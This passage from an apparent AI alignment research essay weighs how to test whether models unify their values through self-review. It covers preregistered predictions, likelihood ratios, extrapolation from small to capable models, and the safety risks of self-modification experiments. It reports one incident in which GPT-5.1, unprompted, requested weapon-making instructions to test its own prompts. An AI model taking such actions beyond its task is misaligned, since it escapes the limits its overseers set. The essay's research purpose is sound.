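If the cause works in models of any size, defenders of the threshold claim are right about the mechanism but wrong that it needs a very capable agent. Developers could then produce unified goals by adding the feature to an ordinary model. If only large models respond, the threshold claim gains its best support so far, and testing medium-sized models would show roughly where the effect begins. Researchers can measure how much the effect depends on size by subtracting the effect of review in small models from its effect in large ones, which gives (60 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 50 points. The difference is zero if the cause works equally well at every size.

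If large models unify their values without any review, something other than review is responsible. If no model unifies its values even with review, the result counts against the proposed cause within the tested range, as long as the measure works on a comparison model trained to have one goal. If a model scores well only in the situations it reviewed, it has probably just added exceptions to its old values.

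Both sides should publish their predictions before the experiment. Suppose a defender gives a 70% chance that 16 rounds of review will raise the largest model's score by at least 20 points, and a sceptic gives 15%. If the rise occurs, the likelihood ratio is 70/15, or about 4.7, and someone who began with even odds should become 82% confident in the defender's view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 30/85, and their confidence should fall to 26%. Either result would be much more informative than the rise in preference coherence across finished models, for which a plausible ratio was only 1.2.

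A defender could still argue that a negative result only shows that self-editing changed the model too little. That objection is sometimes reasonable, since GPT-4o edited itself for 101 rounds with almost no effect. The researchers should therefore check that each round changes the model's behaviour, and the defender should say in advance how many effective rounds would be enough. If scores stay flat from one round to 16, it becomes harder to argue that one more round would have raised them.

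A positive result has a different weakness, because a property that researchers plant may not arise on its own. A scientist who implants a tumour in a mouse can learn how the tumour grows, but not how often mice get tumours. Similarly, if a model merged its values after 16 rounds of review, that would show that reflection can have this effect. It would not show that future developers will build systems that review themselves in this way, or that such systems will do so unprompted. Africa and Mani likewise leave open whether their artificial faults represent natural ones well.

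### The extrapolator's circle

Even a clear result in small models might not apply to much more capable ones. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the "extrapolator's circle". To know that a model organism is a good guide to its target, a researcher has to know that the two are alike in the relevant respects. But a researcher who knew that much about the target would hardly need the model.

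Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms one stage at a time. Researchers first work out how a cause produces its effect in the model, then check the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. Scientists can judge which animal is the better guide to humans by studying how human liver cells process the poison, without waiting to see how many people get cancer. Turner's demand for a shared causal mechanism is similar, but Steel adds a way to look for one when researchers have only partial knowledge of the target.

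The stages of reflection might be noticing a conflict, regarding it as a loss, deciding on a general principle, and following that principle in new situations. Researchers could examine each stage in the most capable models available, even if those models have never merged their values. They could test, for example, whether these models prefer a general principle to a list of exceptions, and whether training on a principle in one setting changes their choices in another. If small and large models differed sharply at one of these stages, the small ones would be a poor guide to the large ones.

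Unlike human liver cells, however, AI above the supposed threshold does not exist. Comparing mechanisms can extend a finding from small models to the best current ones, but going further means assuming that the mechanism stays the same. The commenter who predicted that a superintelligence would refine its shards expects it to become good at changing itself, and that ability could alter the later stages of the mechanism.

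### The risk of a better experiment

The same commenter asked that nobody test the idea on self-modifying systems. Ruthenis warns in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that a small design change can make a safe system dangerous without anyone noticing. This supports the commenter's request, because an experiment that gives a model lasting power over its own values deliberately makes such a change.

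Even Stroganov's experiment, which did not change the models' weights, had an unplanned result. GPT-5.1 tested its new prompts by requesting instructions for making weapons, which Stroganov had not told it to do. This set off a warning from OpenAI's content filter, but the version being tested refused, so nothing dangerous happened.

The danger is probably small for a model with a few billion parameters, no internet access and values that concern only coins and gems. Researchers could start there and agree beforehand on a result that would stop them from moving to a larger model. But each step that makes the experiment a better guide to advanced AI, such as a more capable model, broader values or greater power to edit itself, also makes it more dangerous if the threshold claim is true. A defender of the claim can consistently oppose those steps on safety grounds, but can't also dismiss the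 safer experiments for leaving them out.
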